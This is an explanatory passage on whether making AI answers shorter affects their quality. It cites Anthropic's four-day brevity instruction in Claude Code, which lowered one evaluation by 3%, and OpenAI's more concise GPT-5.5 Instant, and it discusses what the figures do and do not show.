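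In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. The company was about to launch Claude Opus 4.7, which it considered verbose but also smarter on hard problems because of that verbosity. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from the instruction. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and in one of them the instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

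Anthropic tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, which gives fairly direct evidence that the instruction caused the damage. The instruction involved no retraining, so faults in reinforcement learning can't be the cause. The limit on text between tool calls may have removed working notes that the model was using, though Anthropic doesn't say which of the two limits mattered.

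A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT with clearer and more concise answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports the company's figures of about 30% fewer words and, in difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors, 37% fewer inaccurate claims. Answers can evidently get shorter and better at the same time, but the update changed much more than length, so the figures don't isolate the effect of brevity. They also don't include ratings from people who compared long and short versions of the same answer. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, OpenAI later updated the model again, partly to reduce the number of "overly long or bullet-heavy responses".
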